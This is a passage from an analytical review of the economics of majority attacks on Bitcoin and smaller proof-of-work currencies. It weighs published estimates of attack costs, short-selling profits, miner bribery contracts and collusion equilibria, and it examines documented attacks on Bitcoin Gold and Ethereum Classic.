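Rosenthal agrees with Farokhnia and Goharshady's technical analysis but doubts that anybody could carry out the plan. He considers an outsider who wants 30% of the hash power and a 95% chance of getting back at least twice the cost.

The outsider needs 482 EH/s. Over three years, Bitcoin's hash power grew by about 24 EH/s a month, and Bitmain makes an estimated 82% of the machines. If the outsider bought everything Bitmain produced beyond what existing miners needed for replacements, reaching that total would take two years. By then the first machines would be nearly obsolete, since Rosenthal puts their economic life at less than two years. Other miners would also notice that they couldn't buy machines to expand.

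A buyer who outbid the existing miners could acquire machines faster. Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, assume that manufacturers make 3 million machines a year, and 482 EH/s would take about 60% of that output. But they note that prices rose three- to fivefold when demand surged in 2017 and 2018. A similar rise would increase the cost of the machines from $6.8 billion to between $20 billion and $34 billion.

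Rosenthal estimates that the machines would need 9.5 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as the data center Meta is planning in Louisiana. He bases this on the average consumption of all Bitcoin miners, but new machines are more efficient. By Wang and colleagues' figure for current models, 482 EH/s needs about 6.5 gigawatts. Power would still be an obstacle, since that is more than the 5 gigawatts planned for the Louisiana data center.

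The buildings would cost another $27 billion, including interest. This estimate is probably too high, because Rosenthal bases it on AI data centers, which need more advanced cooling and networks than mining does. He leaves it out of his total because the attacker could presumably reuse the buildings for AI afterwards. But if the attacker lost even a third of the $27 billion, the cost of the attack would more than double.

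Rosenthal's total for the hash power is $7.66 billion, made up of $6.8 billion for machines, $340 million in interest and $516 million in running costs. But at his own rate of $0.07 per TH/s per day, running 482 million TH/s for 34 days costs $1.15 billion, not $516 million, so the total should be about $8.3 billion.

### Holding and collecting the bet

To double $8.3 billion, the attacker has to win $16.6 billion. Rosenthal assumes that the attack lowers the price of bitcoin by 20%, from $100,000 to $80,000, so the short position must be $16.6 billion/0.2, or $83 billion. He arrives at the same figure despite his error in running costs because a second error almost exactly cancels it. With the tenfold leverage he assumes, each bitcoin's worth of collateral gains $200,000, but he divides by $180,000.

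The $83 billion is based on a requirement to double the money. An attacker content to break even on average would need about $44 billion, by the condition derived earlier for P's bet. The required position also depends heavily on how far the price falls. If the attack halved the price, $17 billion would be enough.

Rosenthal expects the attacker to use perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that are common on unregulated exchanges such as Binance. With tenfold leverage, the attacker deposits $8.3 billion as collateral for the $83 billion position. A 10% rise in the price of bitcoin would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position before that happens. Rosenthal assumes it does so after a rise of about 8%. He found that if a trader had opened a short position on the first day of each month of 2025, the exchange would have liquidated nine of the twelve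 before the month ended.

A six-day attack would reduce this risk. Lower leverage would too, but it requires a larger deposit. With twofold leverage, the position would survive a price rise of nearly 50%, but the attacker would have to deposit about $42 billion.

Even a successful attacker might not collect the full $16.6 billion, because an exchange pays the winners mainly from the losers' collateral. If the traders on the other side also use tenfold leverage, their combined collateral is $8.3 billion, only half of what they owe after a 20% fall. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover such shortfalls, and Wang and colleagues put the total in these funds at $2.4 billion. When the money runs out, the exchange cuts the winners' positions and therefore their gains. Exchanges did this widely in October 2025, when they liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in various cryptocurrencies.

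In this example, the attacker could collect at most $10.7 billion, which is enough to cover the cost but far less than twice the cost. If the other traders used fiftyfold leverage, the attacker could collect at most about $4 billion. Rosenthal's warning that most of the winnings would disappear is therefore right if the losers are highly leveraged, but not in every case.

Put options avoid most of these problems. The buyer pays a premium at the start and, as Bitfinex's *The Rise of Bitcoin Options* explains, can't lose more than that. The exchange therefore has no reason to close the position if the price rises. Options on listed funds also go through a central clearing system with standard rules for collateral, which makes the winners more likely to get paid.

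But an attacker who uses options needs an even larger position. Suppose bitcoin trades at $100,000 and the right to sell one at that price costs $5,000. If the price falls to $80,000, the buyer gains $15,000 after the premium. To gain $16.6 billion, the attacker needs options on 1.1 million bitcoins, worth $111 billion, and has to pay $5.5 billion in premiums, which the attacker loses if the attack fails.

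### How large the market is

Rosenthal compares the $83 billion with a peak open interest of about $56 billion in the previous year, which he describes as options in one place and futures in another. He then adds just under $20 billion for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, a regulated market, and concludes that even the combined total isn't enough.

Other counts are much higher. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin options just overtook futures for the first time* puts open interest in mid-January 2026 at about $74.1 billion in options and $65.2 billion in futures, a total of $139 billion. Much of the difference may be options on listed funds, which CryptoSlate includes. Bitfinex put the options on BlackRock's fund alone at roughly 52% of all Bitcoin options.

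More recent figures are lower. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Options Open Interest Reaches $37.70 Billion* (2026) put options open interest at $37.7 billion on 27 October 2026. Its *Bitcoin (BTC) Options Open Interest Rises 3.60% to $28.36 Billion* (2026) put it at $28.4 billion four days later. Many contracts had probably expired at the end of the month. Whale Alert's *Bitcoin futures open interest tops $50 billion* (2026) reported on 30 September that futures open interest had passed $50 billion for the first time that year, which contradicts CryptoSlate's figure for January. The sources evidently don't all count the same exchanges.

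| Date | Contracts | Open interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Options | Just over $20 billion | Farokhnia and Goharshady |
| Peak in 2025 | Options or futures | $56 billion | Rosenthal |
| January 2026 | Options | $74.1 billion | CryptoSlate |
| January 2026 | Futures | $65.2 billion | CryptoSlate |
| September 2026 | Futures | More than $50 billion | Whale Alert |
| Late October 2026 | Options | $28.4–37.7 billion | EconoTimes |

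The autumn figures add up to roughly $80–90 billion, about the size of the position Rosenthal says the attacker needs. In January, the same position would have been 60% of the market. So it's no longer safe to claim that the whole market is too small, but the attacker would still need to be by far its largest trader. To break even, the attacker would need a position equal to a third of the January total or half of the autumn total.

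An attacker's position could exceed current open interest, because open interest grows when two traders open a new contract. The attacker is limited more by how quickly other people will take the opposite side. According to Wang and colleagues, Bitcoin's open interest has never risen by more than $5.1 billion in a week. At that pace, an $83 billion position would take 16 weeks to build and a $44 billion position nearly nine, even if the attacker accounted for the entire increase.

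The market is also becoming more suitable for an attacker who wants to stay anonymous. Exchanges that run on a blockchain often don't check their customers' identities. *Decentralised perpetual futures open interest hits $26bn record* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that open interest in perpetual futures on such exchanges reached a record $26 billion in October 2026, although this may include contracts on assets other than Bitcoin. Wang and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could extract only $80 million there, because large orders would move the price too much.

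### How much the attacker could take out

Wang and colleagues argue that open interest greatly overstates what an attacker can win. They propose a measure called the liquidity-adjusted security budget, which is the cash an attacker could withdraw divided by the cost of the attack. For Bitcoin in January 2026, they estimate that an attacker could withdraw $1.02 billion from an attack costing $24.1 billion, or about four cents for every dollar spent.

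Their explanation centres on market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell and so make large trades possible. A market maker loses money when it buys from somebody who knows the price is about to fall. Unusually heavy selling makes it more suspicious, so it offers to buy less, and the attacker has to sell the rest at worse prices. In 10,000 simulated attacks, market makers became 95% sure of an attack after a median of 80 minutes. The attacker's median takings were $890 million, and no attack made a profit.

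The simulation results depend on how suspicious market makers are assumed to be. Wang and colleagues based this assumption mainly on the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, then tested the model against the same event, which they acknowledge is circular. Traders in 2022 were reacting to public news that an exchange was failing. A large sale of futures is much more ambiguous, since a fund that owns bitcoins might sell futures to reduce its risk.

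The same problem affects their claim that building the position slowly doesn't help. They calculate a chance of detection above 95% over 30 days. A 10% daily chance would produce that result, but a 1% daily chance would give only a 26% chance of detection over the same 30 days.

Their cost estimate has problems too. It covers 382 EH/s, which is 51% of the 750 EH/s they give for the whole network, but an outsider who added that much would control only 34% of the new total. On the other hand, their figure of $24.1 billion for 382 EH/s is $63 per TH/s, more than four times Rosenthal's price. At his price, an outsider could match all 750 EH/s for $10.6 billion. That is still ten times the $1.02 billion that Wang and colleagues think the attacker could withdraw, so their conclusion about outsiders holds even if their cost estimate is much too high. Their estimate of the cash is less certain, but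 it would have to be about ten times too low before an outsider who matched the whole network could break even.

### Miners who already have the hash power

An insider with 30% of the hash power doesn't have to buy machines, power or buildings. Its hash power also helps an attack more than a newcomer's would. As Gans and Halaburda point out, moving it to the secret branch weakens the honest chain. The insider then competes with only the other 70%, so a newcomer would need 43% of the original total to match its ratio of attacking to honest hash power.

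The insider gives up the rewards it would have earned by mining honestly, which over 34 days come to 4,590 bitcoins. Rosenthal values these at $425 million. He adds nearly $1.5 billion for the year after the attack, assuming bitcoin's price stays 20% lower, for a total of almost $2 billion. But in calculating the $1.5 billion, he appears to treat the number of blocks the insider finds in a year, about 15,750, as the number of bitcoins it loses. At 3.125 bitcoins per block, the insider would earn about 49,000 bitcoins in a year. A fifth of that is worth about $0.9 billion at the price Rosenthal uses, so the total is about $1.3 billion.

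The loss might be smaller for a miner who plans to leave the business. Rosenthal notes that the block reward will halve again in April 2028 and that some mining companies are converting their sites to AI data centers. He suggests that a miner with worn-out machines might see an attack shortly before the halving as a way to cash out. Such a miner would lose little beyond the $425 million.

The table compares the three cases, assuming a 95% chance of success and a 20% fall in the price.

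| | Outsider | Insider who keeps mining | Insider about to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack | $8.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Short position needed to break even | $44 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion |
| Short position needed to double the money | $83 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion |

If the fall in price were permanent, an insider who kept mining would lose more than one year's revenue. On Budish's figures, a 30% share of Bitcoin's equipment is worth $3.75 billion, and a permanent 20% fall would halve its value. The insider would then need a short position of about $12 billion to break even.

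The market could supply bets of this size. The insider about to quit would need a position smaller than the record weekly increase in open interest. Even Wang and colleagues' estimate of the available cash, $1.02 billion, is more than twice that insider's cost. Their finding that attacks lose money therefore depends on including hardware in the attacker's costs, and an insider already owns the hardware.

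The insider's greater difficulty is staying hidden. Rosenthal points out that Bitcoin's public hash power would drop by 30%, while the largest drop in the previous year was 16%. Observers could notice the missing pool even before the statistics were reliable, because miners usually label the blocks they find. The chance that a pool with 30% of the hash power finds none of 20 consecutive blocks is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand, and those blocks would take under five hours. Anyone watching would soon suspect that pool of an attack.

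Exchanges could then demand more confirmations for deposits or freeze suspicious accounts. They would have to wait for 24 blocks instead of six to reduce the attacker's chance of success below 0.1%. Rosenthal thinks this would be impractical as a general rule, because much of the software that uses Bitcoin has the six-block convention built in. Exchanges might still do it for a few days in an emergency. Early detection could also help the attacker, because the news that a large pool had gone silent might lower the price by itself.

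The risk of being identified matters more. Under Ford and Böhme's first premise, P can join anonymously, which protects P from the courts. But a miner with 30% of the hash power has employees, buildings and electricity contracts that could identify it. Exchanges could then refuse to pay it, and the traders on the losing side of its bet could sue.

It's also unclear who the insider could be. The largest publicly traded mining company that Wang and colleagues mention, MARA, had 52.5 EH/s at the end of 2025, or 7% of the network total they give. Pools are much larger, but their members own the machines and can leave. When Poolin stopped its members from withdrawing their money in 2022, about half of the pool's hash power left quickly. The members of an attacking pool would notice even sooner if it stopped finding blocks, unless the operator kept paying them from its own funds.

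### Smaller currencies

Smaller currencies are cheaper to attack, but that alone doesn't make shorting them profitable. If an attack costs a hundredth as much as one on Bitcoin, but the market for short positions is only a thousandth as large, the attacker is worse off. Rosenthal ignores derivatives on other coins because their open interest is smaller.

Wang and colleagues' measure suggests that the cost of an attack and the cash it would bring in are both lower for smaller currencies, and fall roughly together. An attacker would recover 4.2% of the cost with Bitcoin, 4.4% with Bitcoin Cash and 5.4% with Ethereum Classic. But these figures again assume that the attacker buys the hardware. On a small currency, an attacker may be able to rent it or use machines that normally mine another currency. Rosenthal puts the rent for Bitcoin machines at about $0.10 per TH/s per day, which is 0.7% of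 the purchase price. A Bitcoin miner could switch its machines to Bitcoin Cash for a day, give up about $0.10 per TH/s in revenue, and switch back.

If Wang and colleagues are right that the attacker could withdraw 4.4% of the purchase cost, a one-day attack on Bitcoin Cash would be profitable. A large Bitcoin miner could use its own machines, but an outsider would struggle to rent enough. Wang and colleagues found that the main rental market had only 2–3 petahashes per second available, less than a hundredth of an exahash per second.

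Many coins are too small for this plan. If no exchange offers futures on a coin and nobody lends it, P can't bet against it, however cheap the attack is, and has to make money from double spending instead.

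## How rational miners could be brought to collude

Few miners, if any, own 30% of Bitcoin's hash power, so the insider who could attack most cheaply may not exist. Several smaller miners could have that much between them, but they would have to act together. A proof that honest mining is a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out such collusion, because it only shows that no miner gains by deviating alone. Zhang and colleagues describe a contract that pays miners to attack together, and Yeo and Zhang describe a coalition that shuts out all other miners and shares their rewards. Both groups prove that joining is an equilibrium. But unless a few miners are very large, staying honest is usually an equilibrium too, so the outcome depends on what miners expect one another to do.

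### Earlier work on bribery

Azouvi and Hicks credit Joseph Bonneau with first proposing, in 2016, that an attacker could rent a majority of the hash power for a short time instead of buying it, for example by bribing existing miners. Liao and Katz (2017), in *Incentivizing Blockchain Forks via Whale Transactions*, studied bribes paid through a transaction with an extremely large fee, which miners can collect only by leaving the current chain for the attacker's branch. McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Smart contracts for bribing miners*, removed the need for the briber and the miners to trust each other by using smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. One of their contracts pays miners in ether for producing empty Bitcoin blocks, so that no Bitcoin payments go through. Zhang and colleagues build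 on this work by adding a refund if too few miners join, while Yeo and Zhang use no bribe.

A bribe paid in the currency under attack is less attractive because the attack may reduce the currency's value. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018), which summarizes work by McCorry and colleagues, makes this objection. The objection doesn't apply to bribes paid in ether for an attack on Bitcoin. As evidence that some people would pay for sabotage, the article cites a threat by the founder of the mining pool BTC.TOP to spend $100 million on killing a rival version of Bitcoin.

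*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) distinguishes bribes paid for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. The second kind costs the briber less if the attack fails, but the miner bears the risk that too few others will take part. A refund can reduce a similar risk for the people who put up the money. Bell (2017) suggested one for a lawful purpose in *Trustless Segwit activation bounty protocol (aka. bribing the miners)*. Supporters of a change to Bitcoin's rules would pledge money that miners would receive only if the change took effect and that would otherwise be refunded.

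### A contract with a reward and a refund

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, an attacker can try to reverse a payment without having any hash power. The attacker posts a contract on a separate blockchain and deposits prize money in it. Miners join by committing their hash power and paying a deposit. Once the members have more than a set share of the hash power, which must be at least half, the contract requires them to mine a branch without the payment. If the attack succeeds, they get their deposits back and split the prize in proportion to their hash power. If too few miners join before the deadline, everyone gets a refund. A member who disobeys loses the deposit.

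Suppose five miners each have 20% of the hash power, and a majority is enough for the attack to succeed. Each would earn 10 from honest mining. The prize is also 10, so each member of a successful attack receives 2 from it and earns 12 in total. Miners on the losing side earn nothing. The table shows what one miner earns, depending on what the other four do.

| How many of the other four take part | Stay honest | Attack without a contract | Join the contract |
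|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Zhang and colleagues analyse two games. In the first, miners choose between honest mining and attacking, without a contract. Their first theorem is that everyone mining honestly is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse. A lone attacker earns 0 instead of 10.

In the second game, miners choose between honest mining and joining the contract. Members mine honestly until they have a majority, so a miner who joins alone still earns 10. The contract works only if members obey it, and the second theorem gives a deposit large enough to ensure that they do. The deposit must exceed the reward for collusion plus the largest amount that a miner on the losing side can gain or lose. In the example, it must exceed 12 plus 0. Without a deposit, three members who distrusted one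 another might all go back to honest mining, because anyone who attacked without enough support would earn nothing. With a deposit of 13, a member does better to obey even if the others desert, since obeying earns 0 while deserting earns 10 but loses the 13.

The third theorem is that if any group of miners switches from honest mining to the contract, its members earn at least as much as before. Each member still earns 10 in a group of two and earns 12 in a group of three. The fourth theorem is that everyone joining the contract is a strict equilibrium. A single miner who leaves can't stop the other four from attacking, and earns 0 instead of 12.

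### Whether anyone would join first

Joining is weakly dominant in the second game. It never pays less than staying honest, whatever the others do, and sometimes pays more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that miners will join one after another until the attack goes ahead. But the first two to join gain nothing when they join. If a miner expects nobody else to join, both choices pay 10, so everyone mining honestly is still a Nash equilibrium, though no longer a strict one.

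Some game theorists would reject that equilibrium. Azouvi and Hicks describe work by Halpern and Teague, who repeatedly delete weakly dominated strategies and keep only the equilibria that survive. In the example, this removes honest mining at the first step. The reasoning is that a miner who sees even a tiny chance of two others joining should join too, because joining has no downside.

In practice, joining probably has a cost, such as time and lost interest on the deposit. Suppose it is 0.1. A miner who joins alone then earns 9.9 instead of 10, so honest mining by everyone is a strict equilibrium again. This equilibrium is fragile, because a 5% chance that exactly two others will join is enough to cover the cost. But if miners fear prosecution and count that risk as a cost of 3, even the third member, whose decision starts the attack, is better off staying out. A miner would then join only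 if there were roughly a 25% chance that the attack would go ahead without it.

Weak dominance therefore predicts behaviour well only if joining takes almost no effort or expense. Azouvi and Hicks complain that models often treat a coalition as a single player and ignore what it takes to form one, such as communicating to agree on a plan. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that these attacks may be hard to organise because every miner has to know about the contract, and that some miners may refuse out of altruism.

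Miners also face such choices repeatedly. Naderi and Gramoli point out that an equilibrium of a single round may not be an equilibrium of the repeated game, because players learn from earlier rounds. For instance, if a contract fails to attract enough members, everyone can see which accounts joined it, and exchanges or other miners may treat the owners of those accounts differently afterwards.

The contract makes it safer to collude, but the miners could already have gained by attacking together. In the first game, honest mining withstands any coalition of two but not a coalition of three, whose members would earn 12 each. Honest mining also fails the weaker standard of coalition-proof equilibrium, which only requires an equilibrium to withstand plans that no smaller group within the coalition would want to abandon. The three miners' plan is one of these, because any one or two members who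 returned to honest mining would earn 10 each instead of 12.

### If the attack lowers the price

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for a successful attack is larger than the reward for honest mining. In the example, a miner who joins a successful attack earns 12, of which 10 comes from ordinary mining and is in the currency under attack. If the attack lowers that currency's price by 30%, the 10 falls to 7 and the total falls to 9, even if the prize of 2 is paid in another currency. Joining is then no longer weakly dominant, because the miner who completes the majority earns 9 instead of 10.

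But if three others have already joined, a miner gets 9 by joining and 0 by staying out. So everyone joining is still a strict equilibrium, even though all five miners would be better off if nobody had joined. A falling price makes the attack less likely to start, but it doesn't give any single member a reason to leave.

Miners also lose future income, and much of the value of their equipment, if the currency collapses. Hasu, Prestwich and Curtis argue that this makes many of the attacks that academics fear irrational. The argument is a good one for miners as a group, but a small miner suffers these losses whenever the attack succeeds, whether or not it took part. Taking part adds to its expected loss only to the extent that it makes success more likely.

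Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that an attacker can bribe miners for much less than they would lose if the attack succeeded. Suppose a miner would lose $10 million of future income if Bitcoin collapsed, and its participation raises the attack's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Participating then costs the miner only $10,000 on average, plus the rewards it gives up during the attack, and the attacker needs to pay it only slightly more than that total. The smaller the miners are, the less each affects the outcome, and the cheaper they are to bribe as a group.

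Newman's bribes also deal with the weakness in Zhang and colleagues' contract. The attacker pays for each block on the attacking branch, and pays more when a single block affects the outcome more. Newman proves that, at every stage of the race, attacking is the best choice for each miner small enough that the payments cover its losses. In this model, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for all of these miners to participate, so they don't have to hope that others will go first.

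Newman's main example is an attack that bribes miners to reverse about a day of Bitcoin's history. It assumes that miners with 60% of the hash power accept the bribes, that none of them has more than 5%, and that success would make all future mining worthless. Under these assumptions, the attack would almost certainly succeed and would cost the attacker less than $310 million on average, at 2023 prices. Compensating every miner in full would cost about $25 billion.

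The low average depends on the attacker being able to promise far more. If the race went badly, the payments could reach $60 billion, and miners must believe the attacker would pay. Newman suggests the attacker could perhaps insure against this unlikely outcome, but doesn't explain who would sell the insurance. The 60% figure is an assumption, since nobody outside the industry knows exactly who controls the hash power. Newman expects the method to save little on Ethereum, where slashing would make each participant bear more of the cost.

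### The outside system and the victims

A miner who joins the contract of Zhang and colleagues has to trust its information about the attack. Zhang and colleagues assume that a perfect source, perhaps using secure hardware, reports what happens on the target blockchain. In the example, a mistake could cost an obedient member the deposit of 13 as well as the bonus of 2. If everyone would otherwise mine honestly, the attack benefits its members only if the chance of such a mistake is below 2/15, or about 13%. A larger deposit lowers this limit, to about 1.5% for a deposit of 130, although Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker can ask for a large deposit because obedient members get it back.

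The blockchain that runs the contract, like the outside system in Ford and Böhme's argument, must itself be safe from profit-seeking attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest a system in which approved computers vote and fewer than a third are faulty. But if somebody has approved the operators, a court can probably find them and order them to freeze the contract.

The model also leaves out the victim, who may be able to learn of the attack by reading the contract, since it has to specify which payment to reverse. If the victim is an exchange, it could delay the withdrawal, freeze the attacker's account, or make a counteroffer. In the example with a stable price, suppose the exchange promises that if two or more miners join the contract, it will top up every other miner's earnings to 13. In the last two rows of the table, staying honest then pays more than joining, and in the first row it pays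 the same. If the miners believe the promise, none has a reason to join, and the exchange may never have to pay.

The attacker can respond by raising the prize, so the result depends on who is willing to spend more. A thief won't spend more than the payment is worth, which is roughly what the exchange stands to lose. An attacker who has also bet heavily against the currency, as in Ford and Böhme's argument, could outbid the exchange. Newman accepts that counter-bribes might be enough in some cases but considers them undesirable.

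Victims would have time to react to Newman's attack as well. With 60% of the hash power on the attacking branch, the attack takes an average of about 750 blocks across both branches, or roughly five days. The honest chain would grow by only one block every 25 minutes, which everybody would notice. Newman replies that users can't undo the damage quickly enough to stop the attacker from making a profit. That may be true of stolen coins the attacker has already sold, but exchanges could stop accepting deposits within hours.

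### Shutting out the other miners

A majority of miners can also profit without reversing any payments, by refusing to build on anyone else's blocks. A milder version of this idea, the feather fork, dates from 2013 and works even without a majority. Suppose a miner with 20% of the hash power announces that it will try to replace any block containing payments from a certain address, but will give up if another block appears on top. The miner succeeds if it finds the next two blocks, and the chance of that is 4%. Anyone who includes such a payment therefore has a 4% chance of losing the block reward, an expected loss of about 0.125 bitcoins, and will leave the payment out unless its fee is higher than that. If a second miner of the same size joins the boycott, the risk rises to 16%.

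Yeo and Zhang apply the boycott to miners instead of payments. One miner posts a public message proposing a coalition, and the others reply with their names and hash power. The coalition admits them in random order until its declared hash power reaches a majority. Its members then ignore everyone else's blocks and divide all the rewards. A miner with a share v of the total hash power receives v/V of the rewards if the coalition's share is V, so a miner with 20% in a coalition with 60% receives a third.

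Suppose one of the five miners in the earlier example posts the message. The coalition then has two places left, and the other four miners must decide whether to reply. The table shows the average share of the rewards that one of the four can expect.

| How many of the other three reply | Reply | Don't reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 0% |

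If every other miner replies, the attack will go ahead anyway, and a miner that stays silent gets nothing. Everyone replying is therefore an equilibrium. The proof requires that no single miner be large enough to stop the attack by staying silent.

Yeo and Zhang also prove that miners should report their hash power truthfully. If one of the 20% miners claims only 5%, the coalition may admit a fourth member, and each member's share falls from a third to a quarter. If the miner claims 35%, the coalition may stop at two members, who have only 40% of the hash power, and the attack fails. Posting the message is also rational, because the miner who posts it is sure of a place in the coalition and receives a third of the rewards instead of a fifth. Together, these results show that the attack is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

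When everyone replies, the miner who posted the message gains at the expense of the other four, whose average share falls from 20% to 16.7%. Yeo and Zhang call this a tragedy of the commons. The four would be better off if they all ignored the message, and doing so is also an equilibrium in this example, because a single reply would achieve nothing. Yeo and Zhang acknowledge that their game may have other equilibria. As with the bribery contract, replying is weakly dominant, but only if it costs nothing.

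The model also has one block arriving in every time step, however many miners the coalition excludes. On Bitcoin, if 40% of the hash power no longer counts, the chain grows by about 86 blocks a day instead of 144. A coalition member with 20% of the total hash power would mine a third of those 86, or about 29, the same as before the attack. As with selfish mining, the members gain new coins only once the software lowers the difficulty. Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025), in *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools*, identify this adjustment as the source of profit in attacks that destroy mining power. At 86 blocks a day, the coalition might have to wait up to 23 days for it.

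Transaction fees could bring a profit sooner. Gans and Halaburda argue that when a majority ignores other miners' blocks, space for transactions shrinks, so the majority can fill its own blocks with the transactions that pay the highest fees. It could do this in short bursts that even honest miners might not detect. Small miners would lose many of their blocks and might quit, which would concentrate mining further.

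### Whether the coalition could stay hidden

Yeo and Zhang assume that the attack goes undetected, and the currency's price stays the same, as long as the coalition excludes fewer than a known number of users, η. If it excludes η or more, the price falls so far that the attack isn't worthwhile. They suggest estimating η from normal network delays, which can make a working computer seem absent, and from how much the number of active users has varied in the past.

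Counting users is a poor way to measure how visible the attack is. In the example, the coalition excludes only two miners, but each of them normally finds about 29 blocks a day. Both would quickly notice that none of their blocks stayed in the chain, and everyone else would see the chain slow down. The coalition would be harder to detect if it excluded only small miners with, say, 2% of the hash power between them, but then a member's income would rise by only about 2%, even after the difficulty had adjusted.

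Inviting miners to collude is also a problem, because an invitation that every miner can find and understand can also be read by traders and by the miners who end up excluded. Yeo and Zhang suggest disguising the contract as something harmless, such as a poll or a fundraiser, or later removing it from the record by starting a new branch from an earlier block. But a disguise that fools traders may also fool the miners it is meant to attract, and removing the contract doesn't help if people have already read it. Yeo and Zhang also mention that the public evidence may deter miners from posting such a contract.

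They still think the most likely reason that nobody has observed such an attack is that it is hard to detect. This is plausible for attacks that exclude a few small miners, but not for a coalition that shuts out 40% of Bitcoin's hash power. They also suggest that miners aren't fully rational, citing auction experiments in which many people don't bid what the item is worth to them, even though that is the best strategy. If even a few miners might misstate their hash power, the rest may not trust the coalition enough to join.

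Yeo and Zhang discuss two countermeasures, neither of which they consider a complete solution. The first is to make the block reward depend on how many miners take part. With five equal miners, if the reward is proportional to the number of participants, a coalition of three receives 60% of the normal reward. Each member gets a third of that, or 20%, the same as from honest mining. If the reward is proportional to the square of the number, each member gets only 12%, so the attack loses money. Participation is hard to measure because a miner can use many names, so they suggest estimating the total hash power instead. The coalition could also switch to a version of the software that pays the old reward.

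The second countermeasure is for several miners to post rival invitations at almost the same time. If each miner can join only one coalition and picks at random, the miners may be too scattered for any coalition to reach a majority. But this fails if miners expect everyone to join whichever coalition appears first, which they can identify because a blockchain records the order in which the invitations arrived.

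## Attacks on real blockchains and what they show about prices and profit

Majority attacks are common on smaller blockchains. Baruwa, Bhattacherjee and colleagues list 31 in *User Perceptions of Cryptocurrency Attacks*, and others have probably gone unreported. The models have to assume how far the price falls after an attack and where the attacker's profit comes from, and these attacks give some evidence about both. In the best-documented cases, the profit came from double spending at exchanges. Prices usually fell but didn't collapse. A 2025 campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero drew on money from outside the system, but nobody has shown that any of it came from a short position.

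### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

Bitcoin Gold split from Bitcoin in 2017 so that people could mine it on ordinary graphics cards. Ethereum Classic is an offshoot of Ethereum. The table lists the main attacks on both, from an appendix to Budish's paper. The second column shows the longest run of blocks that the attacker replaced, and the third shows how long those blocks normally take to mine.

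| Currency and date | Blocks replaced | Normal mining time | Amount taken | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, 16 May 2018 | 22 | 3.7 hours | $18.6 million | $1.0 billion |
| Ethereum Classic, 5 January 2019 | 140 | 31 minutes | $1.1 million | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold, 23 January 2020 | 16 | 2.7 hours | $72,000 | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 | 13 hours | $5.6 million | $860 million |
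| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 | 15 hours | $1.7 million | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 | 25 hours | Unknown | $760 million |

The amounts for Bitcoin Gold may be too high. Fortune's (2018) figure of about $18 million assumes that all 76 suspicious transactions from one wallet were part of the attack. The organisation behind Bitcoin Gold said it could count the attempts but couldn't tell how many had succeeded. After the January 2020 attacks, it said in a statement reproduced by CriptoNoticias that the exchanges' risk controls had probably stopped one or both.

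We know much more about the 1 August 2020 attack on Ethereum Classic. The data firm Bitquery had saved the public branch before the attacker's branch replaced it, and compared the two in *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*. The victim was the exchange OKEx. According to OKEx (2020), the attacker opened five accounts there, deposited another cryptocurrency and exchanged it for Ethereum Classic coins. By 31 July, the attacker had withdrawn 807,260 coins, worth $5.6 million.

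That afternoon, the attacker began mining in secret with hash power rented through NiceHash at double the usual price. The hidden blocks contained payments moving the coins to the attacker's own wallets. On the public branch, the attacker sent the same coins back to OKEx in small amounts and had several hours to sell them and withdraw the proceeds. About twelve hours after starting, the attacker published the hidden branch, and the deposits disappeared from the record. OKEx covered the loss and threatened to stop trading Ethereum Classic if its community didn't prevent further attacks.

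The hash power cost about $192,000, and the attacker received about 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $90,000. The net cost was roughly $100,000, less than 2% of what the attack earned. These figures fit Budish's formula for the net cost well, since this attacker paid about twice as much as honest miners and recovered about half of it. The net cost of the January 2020 attacks on Bitcoin Gold was even closer to zero, because each rewrite needed about $1,700 of rented hash power and earned about the same in block rewards.

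Five days later, somebody attacked Ethereum Classic again, using coins left over from the first attack. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* concludes that the same miner tried to double-spend $3.3 million and succeeded with about $1.68 million, of which the exchange Bitfinex lost $1 million. OKEx says its systems prevented any loss the second time.

In July 2020, an attack on Bitcoin Gold failed after the attacker had spent nearly ten days secretly mining more than 1,300 blocks. The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020) reports that the developers noticed early and privately gave mining pools and exchanges a new version of the software. It contained a checkpoint, a rule to accept only branches that include a particular honest block, so the pools' and exchanges' computers rejected the attacker's branch. According to the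 article, the attacker was trying to collect more than 8,000 coins, worth about $75,000. The reward was then 6.25 coins a block, so 1,300 blocks would have earned 8,125 coins, and the attacker's target may have consisted entirely of mining rewards.

### Double spending or a short position

None of these reports documents a short position. Budish notes that the cryptocurrency press suspected sabotage was part of the motive for the attacks on offshoots of Bitcoin and Ethereum, but gave few details. A short position at an exchange isn't recorded on the attacked blockchain, so investigators who trace coins between wallets wouldn't find it.

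The evidence about Ethereum Classic still suggests ordinary theft. The attacker kept at least 465,444 coins after the first attack and used them in the second. A 10% fall in the price would have reduced the value of those coins by about $330,000. Someone planning to profit from a fall would normally have sold them first.

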